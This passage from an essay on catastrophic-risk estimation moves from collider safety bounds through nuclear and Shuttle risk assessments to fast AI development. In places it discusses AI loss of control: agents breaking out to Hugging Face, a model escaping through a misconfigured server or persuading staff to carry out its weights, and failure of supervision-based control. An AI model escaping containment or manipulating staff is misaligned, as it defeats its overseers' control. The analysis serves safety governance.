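The natural collisions on the Moon that most closely resemble RHIC's are also the rarest, so they give the weakest bound. This is Venn's problem with narrow classes again. The strongest bound requires assuming that iron is as likely as gold to make strangelets and that lower energies are at least as dangerous as higher ones. Both assumptions are reasonable, but they come from theory, so the bound depends on theory more than it appears to.

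The bound from supernovae also depends on an assumption about how long strangelets last. Jaffe and colleagues note that a strangelet might last long enough to come to rest in the Earth and start growing, yet decay long before a cloud of gas became a star. Such strangelets could be dangerous without causing supernovae. They consider this highly contrived, but acknowledge that it means a sufficiently determined pessimist could escape every empirical bound.

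### How a small bound became 120 deaths

The first version of the panel's report was more confident about these numbers. Its bounds from the Moon were ten times weaker than those in the table, and according to Kent it described risks of up to 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Dar and colleagues wrote that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, but they had calculated how long it might take to destroy the Earth. That period contains 50 million ten-year runs, and if the risk per run were as high as the bound of 2 in 100 million, the expected number of destructions would be one.

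In a note added in 2015, Kent guessed at how the panel had gone wrong. It had shown that if RHIC were almost certain to destroy the Earth, cosmic rays should have produced at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and the Moon could hardly have survived them all. But nobody had suggested that disaster was almost certain. If RHIC had a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth, the expected number of dangerous strangelets on the Moon would be about one, and there would be a 37 per cent chance that none had formed. The Moon's survival is therefore hardly any evidence against a risk of that size.

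Kent's better-known criticism is that, with about six billion people alive, a 2 in 100 million chance of killing everyone amounts to 120 expected deaths. On the usual principles of risk analysis, a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certainty of killing the expected number, and Kent doubted that any government would have authorised an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. The panel's weakest published bound, 1 in 100,000, corresponds to 60,000 expected deaths.

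Álvaro De Rújula, one of the physicists who derived the bound from supernovae, called it "absurd" to multiply the figure by the world's population. He had a point, because a bound is not an estimate. The observations were consistent with no risk at all, which is what most physicists expected, so the 120 deaths are not a forecast. Kent accepts this, and argues only that someone who wants to rely on the bound alone should be willing to go ahead even if the risk were as high as the bound allows. That seems right, and it shows that a probability that looks small gives little reassurance when it applies to everyone alive.

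Kent used British policy on radioactive waste to work out how small a bound on the risk would have to be. The policy aimed to keep the yearly risk of an accident that might kill about five people below one in a million. Applied to all of humanity, the same standard implies a yearly risk well below 1 in 10¹⁵, or 1 in 10²² if future generations count. None of the bounds is nearly that low. Kent admits that critics may find such standards utopian or think the benefits of the physics justify some risk, but Brookhaven had not made its case on those grounds.

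After Kent's criticism the panel refined its calculation, which made the bounds from the Moon ten times stronger, and removed the reassuring descriptions. Its members now declined to say what risk would be acceptable and based their case on theory. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, wrote that they had shifted their ground "considerably". He thought the new position might be defensible, but by his account the government had authorised the experiments partly on the basis of the first version, and Brookhaven did not seek approval again. In April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to the uncorrected report.

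This episode concerns safety culture more than physics. The laboratory chose its own reviewers, one of whom had already said in print that the danger was not plausible, and it had no agreed standard of acceptable risk to hold them to. When a critic found a serious mistake, the scientists corrected their paper and the laboratory carried on. Kent wanted experts with no stake in an experiment to help decide how much risk was acceptable, well before the experiment was ready to start. The board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes for an AI project would set its thresholds in much the same way.

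### The Large Hadron Collider

CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) reaches much higher energies than RHIC, which weakened one of the older arguments. Dar and colleagues had calculated that their margin of safety would be about 53,000 times smaller for heavy nuclei in the LHC, because cosmic rays of the necessary energy are much rarer. CERN commissioned a safety report, published in 2003, and then a review of it by five physicists, four of them from CERN's own theory division.

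*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) first estimates that cosmic rays with at least the energy of an LHC collision have struck the Earth more than 3 × 10²² times, equivalent to about 100,000 complete LHC programmes. The equivalent is about a billion programmes for the Sun and about 10³¹ for the visible universe. This is strong evidence against any danger that doesn't depend on how fast the collision's products are moving, such as a collision that tips the universe into a different physical state.

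Black holes needed further analysis because any made by the LHC might move slowly, unlike those made by cosmic rays. Under Einstein's theory of gravity, the LHC could not make black holes, but it might if space had extra dimensions that made gravity much stronger at tiny distances, as some theorists had proposed. Ellis and colleagues argued that such black holes would vanish almost immediately by giving off radiation, as Stephen Hawking had predicted in the 1970s. Most physicists accept the prediction, but nobody had observed the radiation directly.

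The review therefore covered the case in which Hawking was wrong. Most of the black holes would carry electric charge, and charged ones made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and the Sun long ago, with no visible effect. A neutral black hole could pass straight through the Earth, but white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop it. If there were only one or two extra dimensions, black holes would have destroyed such stars well within their observed lifetimes. If there were more, a black hole would grow so slowly that the Earth would last for billions of years.

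For strangelets, the reviewers had new evidence from eight years of results at RHIC. The particles produced there matched the pattern expected from a source at about 1.6 trillion degrees, a temperature at which a strangelet would be extremely unlikely to form. RHIC had also collided copper nuclei, which are similar to iron, and they behaved much like gold nuclei. This supported the assumption behind the strongest of the bounds from the Moon. The LHC's collisions would be at least as hot as RHIC's, so the reviewers thought they were even less likely to make strangelets. The reviewers could rely partly on experience with a less powerful machine, instead of the argument that weakened with energy, because physicists had a theory of how the results should change as the energy rose.

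Ellis and colleagues concluded that there was no basis for any conceivable threat, but they gave no probability of disaster. Opponents sued, but no court got past questions of jurisdiction to consider the science, as Johnson (2009) explains in *The Black Hole Case*. CERN is immune from legal process in its host countries, and nearly every physicist qualified to testify had some stake in the result. An international AI project with CERN's legal status could be equally hard to challenge, and in a new field it might employ an even larger share of the people able to check its claims.

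### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, considered what to believe after reading a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report gives the probability on the condition that its own argument is sound. A reader also has to consider that it may not be. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

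P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Here P(X|A) is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound, and it is the only one of these numbers that the report gives. Suppose the chance of a serious flaw in the argument is only one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe if there is a flaw is also only one in a thousand. The case where the argument is sound contributes 0.999 × one in a billion, or just under one in a billion. The case where it is flawed contributes one in a thousand times one in a thousand, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

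The chance of a flaw in a safety argument is plausibly at least one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers if all papers received the scrutiny that those in leading journals do. Hospital staff get 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong, even though they have every reason to be careful. The supernova argument for RHIC has about thirty steps, and if each had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3 per cent chance of error. Kent misstated one of the panel's bounds by a factor of two in the same paper that criticised the panel's arithmetic, and did not correct the mistake until 2015.

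Mistakes in arithmetic are also easier to find than the other two kinds of error that Ord and colleagues describe, models that leave something out and theories that turn out to be false. In 1954, nine years after Trinity, Los Alamos tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo. Its designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the yield was 15 because they had ignored the contribution of one form of lithium in the fuel. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Los Alamos had used the same kind of physics when it correctly concluded that Trinity would not ignite the atmosphere.

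The collider arguments had similar weaknesses. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* notes that string theory later undermined the assumptions on which Wilczek had dismissed black holes. RHIC had been running for about five years when Tegmark and Bostrom showed that its safety case had not accounted for an observation selection effect. If the Earth had not survived, nobody would be around to notice. They repaired the argument and still found the risk to be very small, but the experts who wrote and checked the original had missed the problem.

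The hardest number to estimate is P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues worked backwards from what a society might accept. If it would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, P(X|not A) would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought it too bold to assume so low a figure without a separate argument.

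A physicist could reply that finding a flaw in a safety argument does not make strangelets more likely. Jaffe and colleagues made this point about the attacks on their bounds. If one of the thirty steps in the supernova argument is wrong, there is still no positive reason to think that stable, negatively charged strangelets exist, so the chance of disaster given a flaw may be far below one in a thousand. This is a good reply for colliders, because the feared mechanism required several unlikely things to be true at once. It would be much weaker for a technology where experts thought disaster quite possible before anyone offered a safety argument. The colliders' years of safe running cannot settle the question, since even a risk of one in a million would almost certainly have led to the same outcome.

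Ord and colleagues recommend several independent arguments rather than one very precise one, and praise the work on black holes for taking this approach. A critic has to suppose that Hawking radiation fails, that the black holes lose their charge, and that the evidence from dense stars is misleading. If each of the three arguments had a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, and the failures were unrelated, the chance of all three failing would be one in a billion. But the failures may be related. Kent had warned that the theoretical and empirical arguments for RHIC's safety shared assumptions, so a single surprise in physics could weaken both.

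### A bad joint between two magnets

On 19 September 2008, nine days after the first beam had gone round the LHC, engineers were raising the current in one sector's magnets, with no beam running. A connection between two magnets failed, and high-pressure helium burst out of the cooling system. CERN Courier reported that this was the last circuit left to test. Physics World's *LHC report confirms electrical fault* (2008) gives the loss as about six tonnes of liquid helium and the number of magnets needing repair as up to 29. CERN said that the safety procedures had worked and nobody had been in danger, but its director general called the accident "unforeseen".

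The safety review, published that same year, covered what colliding particles could do, and the electrical fault did not invalidate any of it. Physicists could be nearly certain that the LHC would not destroy the Earth because its collisions had 10³¹ natural precedents. Its magnets had no such precedents, and its engineers did not know that a bad electrical connection was about to damage the machine.

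At CERN these two kinds of failure were separate, since a bad joint cannot produce a strangelet, but in an AI project one may lead to the other. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face through a chain of ordinary software flaws, and if a model escaped control, it might well do so through a badly configured server. A theoretical argument that a model was safe inside its test environment would then hold only if that environment were well engineered.

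### What AI has in place of physics

AI developers have no quantity like energy whose gains and losses they can add up. Physical laws limit how much computing a data centre can perform, but they place no useful limit on what a model might achieve with it. Persuading an official or finding a flaw in a bank's software takes very little energy. It is also unclear which assumptions are pessimistic, because a more capable model could do more harm but might be less dangerous if it understood its instructions better.

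AI has no good natural precedent either. The cosmic-ray argument works because cosmic rays already cause collisions at higher energies than any collider can reach. AI developers can point to earlier models that caused no catastrophe, but those models were weaker than the next one, which may be the first to have the abilities people fear. The nearest natural case of a general intelligence spreading across the world is our own species, and its spread harmed many other species.

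In late 2023 AI Impacts wrote that researchers had no agreed way to calculate the risk of extinction from AI. The estimates it collected ranged from about 1 per cent, given by two self-described optimists, to near certainty, given by the theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The median answer in a survey of AI researchers was between 5 and 10 per cent, depending on how the question was worded. These estimates are considered opinions and were not derived from a theory, as Dar and colleagues' bound was. Five per cent is more than 10,000 times the risk at which Compton supposedly would have stopped.

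In 2025 Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and three of his students proposed that AI companies should calculate the "Compton constant", the probability that people lose control of an extremely powerful AI. Tegmark's own estimate was about 90 per cent. He based it on a mathematical model of a popular control plan, in which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones, and on assumptions about how often the supervision would fail as the gap in ability grew. He hoped that estimates from several companies would build political support for common safety rules.

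The name "Compton constant" suggests a closer parallel with the first atomic test than there is. Compton's number probably came from no calculation, and the physicists who did calculate gave no number. Tegmark's figure is also an estimate, not a bound, and is conditional on his model. The formula of Ord and colleagues allows for the chance that a model is wrong, which can lower a very high figure just as it can raise a very low one. If there is an even chance that Tegmark's model is sound, his 90 per cent becomes an overall probability anywhere between 45 and 95 per cent, depending on how likely a loss of control would be if the model were wrong. Most of the disagreement about AI risk is over that likelihood, so the calculation is unlikely to change many minds. But unlike a bare opinion, it gives critics specific assumptions to challenge.

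As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a theoretical upper bound on the risk from advanced AI that other researchers accept. Better mathematics may not be enough to produce one. Computer programs can now check a proof line by line, which removes most of the arithmetical mistakes that worried Ord and colleagues. But a proof about an AI system is only useful if its definitions match the real system and the people around it. The designers of Castle Bravo made their mistake in matching their assumptions to the real system, not in their arithmetic.

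In the 1970s, biologists who had learned to combine DNA from different organisms feared creating a deadly new microbe, but they could not calculate the chance of doing so. In 1974 a committee under the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to suspend some of these experiments, and they did. The next year, a conference at Asilomar in California allowed most of the work to resume under strict rules, which regulators loosened as experience accumulated. Berg later said that biologists had overestimated the danger, but that caution was sensible because they had no data at the time. An AI project could follow this example if its rivals also agreed to wait and its early mistakes were small enough to learn from.

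Settled physics let the builders of the bomb and the colliders rule out specific routes to disaster. Once someone had named a mechanism, they could often show that it would not cause a disaster even under the worst assumptions about everything they had not measured. AI developers can do this for a few narrow routes. For example, if a lab physically limits how much data can leave its servers each day, it can calculate the shortest time in which anyone could copy a large model's files over the network. That minimum holds however clever the model is, but it covers only copying over the network, and the model might still persuade an employee to carry the files out.

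## Learning accident rates from operation, and what faster development changes

When engineers cannot use physics to rule out an accident, they can estimate its likelihood from the failure rates of the machine's parts, or run the machine and count its accidents. NASA and the nuclear industry have done both for decades, so their records show how wrong the calculations were and how long it took to find out. An AI project could try the same methods, but its models would probably change much faster than any reactor or spacecraft did.

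### Calculating a rate from the parts

Probabilistic risk assessment estimates a system's accident rate by combining the failure rates of its parts along each sequence of failures that could cause one. The first full assessment of nuclear power was the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which took about sixty people three years. American power reactors of the kind it covered had then run for some 200 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) without melting any fuel, which was far too little experience to reveal a rare accident.

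The analysts drew two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a fault, such as a burst pipe, and branches depending on whether each safety system works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one safety system and works backwards to the broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it. The whole system may never have failed, but industry has run thousands of similar pumps and valves, so analysts know roughly how often those fail.

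Suppose a cooling pipe bursts once in 1,000 years of operation, and the core then melts unless emergency cooling works. Emergency cooling fails if both of its pumps fail to start or if the one valve they share sticks shut. Each pump fails one time in 100, and the valve one time in 10,000.

- Both pumps fail: 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in 10,000
- Emergency cooling fails: 1 in 10,000 (pumps) + 1 in 10,000 (valve) = about 2 in 10,000
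- The core melts: 1/1,000 × 2/10,000 = 2 in 10 million per year

The first line is correct only if the pumps fail independently. Suppose that one pump failure in twenty has a cause that stops both, such as a flood or a mechanic who makes the same mistake twice. That cause alone disables both pumps 5 times in 10,000, and the chance of a melted core rises to about 7 in 10 million per year.

*Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) gives an extreme example of such a common cause. In March 2011 a tsunami disabled 12 of the 13 backup diesel generators at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. If each generator had a one in ten chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, 12 of them would fail in the same year about once in 100 billion years.

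The 1975 analysts drew attention to common causes of failure. They estimated the chance of a core melting at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. They admitted that they could not prove they had included every important accident sequence, but thought it unlikely that they had missed one that would change the overall risk much. Within four years, after a critical review, the Commission announced that it did not consider the study's estimates of overall risk reliable.

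The study was still useful, because an assessment can rank dangers correctly even if its estimate of the total risk is wrong. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, a guide from the Commission's research office, point out that the study found small pipe breaks could matter more than the large ones designers had concentrated on.

### The Shuttle's odds, before and after

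Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, reported that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100. At the managers' rate, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought a mature rocket might manage 1 in 50, and perhaps a little better than 1 in 100 with special care. NASA officials replied that those rockets were uncrewed, and that because the Shuttle carried people, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman questioned whether this described the Shuttle's actual reliability or the reliability it ought to have.

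The 24 successful flights before *Challenger*'s last launch could not show whether the managers or the engineers were right about the risk. A run of 24 safe flights was almost certain at the managers' figure of 1 loss in 100,000 flights, but it also had a 79 per cent chance at the engineers' figure of 1 in 100. The first accident was much more informative, because the chance of losing a Shuttle within 25 flights was only about 1 in 4,000 on the managers' figure. By the end of the programme, NASA had lost two Shuttles in 135 flights. The chance of at least two losses was about one in a million on the managers' figure and 39 per cent on the engineers'.

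Even the engineers were probably too optimistic about the early flights. In 2011 NASA staff recalculated the risk of past flights using what they had learned in thirty years. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011), citing the newspaper *Florida Today*, reports a risk of 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights, 1 in 10 on the next 16, and 1 in 90 by the end. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett) gives 1 in 12 for the first flight, from the same line of analysis.

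These numbers also come from a model. At those rates, NASA should have expected to lose two or three crews in the first 25 Shuttle flights, and it lost one. The chance of completing the first 24 safely was about 7 per cent. If the recalculation is right, the early record was misleading, because a lucky run looked like evidence that the Shuttle was safe.

Some estimates made during the Shuttle programme came closer to the real risk than others, so programme manager John Shannon was only partly right that "there was no way to know at the time". Benjamin and colleagues list these estimates. In 1982 one firm relied on engineering judgment and put the risk between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. A year later another analyst used more data and got about 1 in 35, which was still too low by the later reckoning but nearer than either figure Feynman heard at NASA. NASA's own assessments in 1995 and 1998,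 which covered only some of the Shuttle's systems, gave 1 in 131 and 1 in 234, so greater detail did not reliably make the estimates more accurate.

### How many reactor accidents?

Raju compares the accident rates that reactor manufacturers have calculated with the rate observed in operation. He counts eight accidents that seriously damaged the core of a commercial reactor: two at Saint-Laurent in France, one each at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Greifswald in East Germany, and three at Fukushima. The world's reactors had run for 15,247 reactor-years by the end of 2012, so there was one such accident in about 1,900 reactor-years. For its new design, the EPR, the French company Areva had calculated a rate of 7.08 × 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year, or one accident in 1.4 million reactor-years.

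If accidents happen independently and at a constant rate, the Poisson formula gives the chance of seeing exactly n of them:

P(n) = (λT)ⁿ × e^(−λT) / n!

Here λ is the rate per reactor-year and T is the number of reactor-years, so λT is the number of accidents to expect. At Areva's rate:

- λT = 7.08 × 10⁻⁷ × 15,247 = 0.0108
- Chance of at least one accident = about 1 per cent
- P(8) = 0.0108⁸ × e^(−0.0108) / 40,320 = about 5 × 10⁻²¹

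Even at one accident in 10,000 reactor-years, the American regulator's target, the chance of eight or more would be about 1 in 5,000.

This calculation treats the three Fukushima reactor failures as independent, although the same wave caused them all. Raju repeats his analysis with Fukushima as a single accident and still finds the manufacturers' rates extremely improbable. A more serious weakness is that no EPR was running in 2012. Areva claimed that the EPR would be much safer than older reactors, and accidents at older reactors alone cannot refute that claim.

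Raju therefore tries a model in which safety improves steadily as the industry gains experience. Areva's figure still looks very implausible, but he assumes that reactors have become at most 50 times safer since the early commercial ones. Areva's rate is more than 700 times lower than the historical average, so his assumption excludes most of the improvement Areva claimed. He has shown that the historical record doesn't support Areva's figure, but whether the new design is 700 times safer depends on the engineering.

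Siu and colleagues, writing for the American regulator, object that this kind of pooling treats reactors as "exchangeable", as if they all had the same design and worked under the same conditions. Assessments of American boiling-water reactors alone differ by a factor of about 20. Plants have also changed over time, partly because of earlier accidents. An inspector cannot use a single worldwide rate to decide whether a particular plant needs another generator.

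The choice of what to count also makes a large difference:

| What the analyst counts | Accidents | Reactor-years | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core melts at commercial reactors, with Fukushima as one | 3 | 15,080 | 1 in 5,000 | Benjamin and colleagues |
| Core damage at commercial reactors | 8 | 15,247 | 1 in 1,900 | Raju |
| Core damage at any reactor ever connected to a grid | 11 | 14,400 | 1 in 1,300 | Cited by Siu and colleagues |
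| Boiling-water reactors with containments like Fukushima's | 3 | 1,900 | 1 in 630 | Cited by Siu and colleagues |
| American light-water reactors | 1 | 3,840 | 1 in 3,840 | Siu and colleagues |

The regulator's argument is persuasive for decisions about one plant. But if analysts may never pool data from different reactors, experience can hardly ever show that a plant's calculated accident rate is too low, because that one plant would have to run for thousands of years. Siu and colleagues do accept that a large gap between pooled and calculated rates should prompt analysts to re-examine their methods.

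The American record is consistent with the American assessments. A typical recent assessment puts the rate of core damage at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, which implies a 17 per cent chance of at least one accident in 3,840 reactor-years. But the record also fits rates from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,250, so half a century of running broadly similar reactors has established the American rate only to within a factor of 80.

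### An allowance for what nobody has understood

NASA funded work by Benjamin and colleagues to find a way to correct its risk calculations before an accident happens. They distinguish unknown risks, which nobody has thought of, from underappreciated ones, which people know about but underestimate. Both Shuttle accidents came from underappreciated risks, since engineers already knew about the O-ring and foam problems. Just before *Challenger*'s last flight, the real risk was about five times what a detailed assessment would have given.

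They then looked for similar gaps elsewhere. The world's reactors had melted their cores about four times as often as the 1975 study predicted, and up to ten times as often in the early years. Among launch systems, the gap was widest for those that engineers had developed in the greatest hurry. The resulting guidelines tell a new programme how far to distrust its own figure:

| Conditions | Likely real risk, as a multiple of the calculated risk | Main precedent |
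|---|---|---|
| At least 125 flights of the same system, with the risk now level | 1 | Several launchers after 125 flights |
| Little time pressure, safety first, familiar technology | about 2 | Delta rocket |
| Moderate time pressure, or strong pressure with safety still first | about 3 | Atlas rocket |
| Strong time pressure, schedule or cost at least equal to safety, new technology | about 5 | Early Shuttle |
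| Extreme time pressure, safety well behind schedule or cost, technology far beyond experience | up to 10 | Soviet Soyuz and Molniya rockets |

If an agency will accept losing one crew in 500 flights and its programme fits the fourth row, the risk it calculates should be no higher than 1 in 2,500.

The guidelines are rough because most rows are based on a single programme, and all the programmes named are in spaceflight. But they are unusual in quantifying safety culture. If two organisations have similar technology, the one that puts its schedule first should expect its accident rate to exceed the calculated rate by a wider margin than the one that puts safety first. The race that the U.S.-China commission recommended would probably belong in the bottom row.

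An AI project could not, however, multiply its own estimate by ten. Benjamin and colleagues warn that their multiples apply only when the calculated risk agrees with that of similar systems that have long operating records and full assessments. No such systems exist for advanced AI. The table can support a forecast that a rushed project will underestimate its risks, but not an estimate of those risks.

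### Why experience made the machines safer

Benjamin and colleagues examined rocket launch systems and found that 28 per cent of launches failed among the first five of each system, compared with about 7 per cent of all launches. The risk typically halved over about the first 40 flights, in both American and Soviet programmes, because engineers removed each cause of failure once they had found it.

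Flying does not reduce risk by itself. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011), the study behind NASA's recalculated odds, finds that the Shuttle's risk fell in steps. It hardly improved over the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with its main causes. It fell by about 40 per cent after *Challenger*, then rose by about 80 per cent when NASA stopped using Freon to apply the fuel tank's foam, because more foam came loose. After *Columbia* it fell by about 35 per cent. The Shuttle's main engines improved more steadily. Feynman counted about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 of them in the first half.

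These programmes could learn because the design changed little from one flight to the next. When NASA redesigned the booster joint, every later crew flew with the new one. An AI lab replaces its models but keeps much of the equipment around them. If it closes a gap in its test environment, the fix can hold for the next model too, at least until a model finds another gap. But if the lab corrects a model through training, the correction may not carry over to a model trained from scratch. A project might therefore learn how to contain its models faster than it learns how to make them trustworthy.

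Engineers also need to be able to tell when something has failed. NASA could take spent boosters apart, whereas OpenAI took weeks to notice the Medicare break-in. Feynman thought that if a risk was actually high, it would produce near failures well before a disaster, but near failures only help people who can recognise them and take them seriously.

Learning from an accident also requires that people survive it and can still make changes. After each Shuttle accident, NASA still had its engineers, records and remaining Shuttles. Chernobyl did far more damage, but other countries could still study it and change their reactors. Most AI accidents would also leave people able to learn from them, but the loss of control that some researchers fear might not. A method that needs one or two accidents to find the true rate cannot work for an accident that can happen only once.

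AI developers have the advantage of many more trials. A common statistical rule is that if something has not happened in N independent trials, one can be 95 per cent confident that its rate is below 3/N. NASA would have needed 300,000 safe flights to support a rate of 1 in 100,000 this way. An AI company can quickly reach 100 million uses of a model, and if a certain failure has not occurred by then, its rate is probably below 3 in 100 million.

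That is good evidence about common faults but weaker evidence about catastrophes, because 10 billion further uses could still bring 300 failures without contradicting it. The rule also requires independent trials, and these are not independent, because attackers search for a request that works and can then repeat it as often as they like. The count also restarts whenever the lab releases a new model.

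### Ten weeks, fourteen years and twelve days

The Shuttle first flew on 12 April 1981. It made 24 flights before the *Challenger* accident on 28 January 1986, an average of about one every ten weeks, and the last of these landed ten days before the accident. NASA then did not launch another crew for 32 months. CERN worked much more slowly. Its member states approved the Large Hadron Collider in December 1994, and the first beam circulated in September 2008, nearly 14 years later. After a faulty magnet joint put the collider out of action, repairs took 14 months. CERN then ran the beams at about half their intended energy for years, until it had strengthened the remaining joints.

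Google released four Gemini 4 models (Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon) between 13 October and 18 November 2026, according to Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*. That is an average of one every 12 days. Argon was Google's first model above its cheaper Flash class in more than seven months, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). It scored 53 on Artificial Analysis' index of model ability, compared with 30 for its predecessor.

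Outside evaluators usually have only weeks to test a model before its release. METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, got access to OpenAI's o3 three weeks before its release in April 2025. The essay on Apollo's lessons for AI proposed giving evaluators at least sixty working days. A team that began a review of that length on Argon on 13 October would finish in January 2027, after three more Gemini 4 models had come out.

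A short development cycle also makes old evidence less useful. A finding that one model could not carry out a certain attack is weak evidence about a successor that scores 23 points higher, and the evaluators may have to start again with less time. Benjamin and colleagues cite research on human error in which a constant shortage of time makes mistakes up to five times as likely. Hurried reviewers would therefore probably miss more, and they would have less evidence to work from.

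But a long schedule does not guarantee a careful review. NASA had more than four years of warnings about the O-rings, and CERN spent nearly 14 years on the collider and still missed the faulty joint. Time helps an organisation that uses it to look for faults, which again depends on its safety culture.

Faster development can even make a machine safer sooner, if how much engineers learn depends on the number of flights rather than the number of years. The Soviet Union developed the Soyuz and Molniya rockets under extreme time pressure, and three of the first five launches failed. But it kept launching them and correcting what went wrong. By 1999 the family had failed in 88 of 1,573 launches, or 5.6 per cent, below the American average of 8.3 per cent. The early failures mostly destroyed rockets and satellites, and the programme could continue despite those losses.

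Software is quicker to repair than a rocket booster. OpenAI tightened its monitoring within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in, and a company can withdraw a faulty model from its own servers within hours. It cannot recall stolen copies or copies it has released for download, so quick repair depends on the lab keeping control of every copy.

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes, and its internal index of ability had risen at a steady rate. It attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and investment. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports, however, that on 29 November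 the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in its growing capabilities. The same article reports that he also credited it for the faster launches but did not claim that the process runs by itself.

The two accounts may be compatible. They could cover different periods, or AI could be helping the lab to release models more often without making ability rise faster. In that case each new model would be a smaller step, and tests of the last one would remain a better guide to the next. The number of days between releases is therefore a poor measure of how fast evidence goes out of date, and a better one would be how much a model changes between full reviews. A project using that measure could release small updates quickly but would have to stop for a long review after a jump like Argon's. If Kavukcuoglu's account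 is right and the effect grows, those jumps will come closer together.

### A fast programme with slow repairs

Physical programmes can also move very fast, as the Manhattan Project did. The Army took it over in 1942 and tested the first bomb at Trinity in July 1945. In the spring of 1944, measurements at Los Alamos showed that plutonium from reactors would not work in the simple design the laboratory had planned, in which a gun fired one piece into another. Within months the laboratory had dropped that design and reorganised around a harder one, which worked at Trinity. The people in charge corrected a major mistake quickly because the measurements were clear and nobody disputed what they meant for the bomb.

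They were slower to correct a danger to their own staff. Physicists at Los Alamos measured how close a plutonium core was to a chain reaction by surrounding it by hand with material that reflected neutrons back into it. On the night of 21 August 1945, Harry Daghlian was working alone with a core when he dropped a brick of tungsten carbide onto it. The core went critical, meaning the chain reaction sustained itself, and the radiation killed him 25 days later.

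The laboratory reviewed its procedures, required at least two people to be present, and began to plan equipment for working from a distance. On 21 May 1946, before that equipment was in use, Louis Slotin demonstrated a similar experiment on the same core. He was holding two halves of a beryllium shell apart with a screwdriver when the screwdriver slipped. He died nine days later, and seven other people in the room received doses of radiation. Los Alamos then stopped doing such experiments by hand.

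Haste only partly explains these accidents. The physicists did not lack a theory, since Slotin understood very well what would happen if the shell closed. Japan had announced its surrender six days before Daghlian's accident, and Slotin's came nine months after Daghlian's. The physicists' wartime habits had outlasted the deadline. Similarly, a government that ended an AI race might find its project still working as if the race were on.

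Everyone else survived these hand experiments because the accidents were limited. Slotin stopped the reaction by knocking the upper half of the shell away, and a core of that size could not have destroyed the laboratory in any case. Los Alamos could therefore survive the same kind of accident twice. An AI project that tested dangerous abilities would have to be sure that its first accident would also be limited, before it had the experience needed to judge this.

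### Attempts to assess AI in the same way

Since 2025 several groups have tried to adapt probabilistic risk assessment to AI. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) accept that the usual method needs changes. An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and breakers and combine their failure rates, but nobody can yet divide a neural network into comparable parts. The network may also fail in ways that no designer included in a fault tree. Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing AI to assessing a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

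Their alternative is to go systematically through a model's abilities, knowledge and access, and trace how each could lead to harm. Assessors then place the likelihood and severity of each harm in broad bands, such as factors of ten, and record their evidence and assumptions. Bands avoid the false precision of a figure like 7.08 × 10⁻⁷, but assessors still have to choose the band, and they must rely mostly on judgment when the harm is unprecedented.

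Cybercrime is an easier place to start because there are past cases to study. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) divides attacks into steps and first uses past cases and intelligence on attackers to estimate the risk with little or no AI. Nine security experts then estimated how much AI would help attackers, given how well models do on certain tests. A computer repeatedly draws from the range of estimates for each step to produce a range for the total risk.

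This is quite close to what reactor analysts do, except that expert opinion replaces many of the failure rates. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends both expert judgment and this kind of simulation for coping with missing data. If the experts' ranges are right, the simulation shows how uncertain the answer is, but it cannot check the ranges themselves. The Shuttle's managers would have got a reassuring range from the same software by entering their own estimates.

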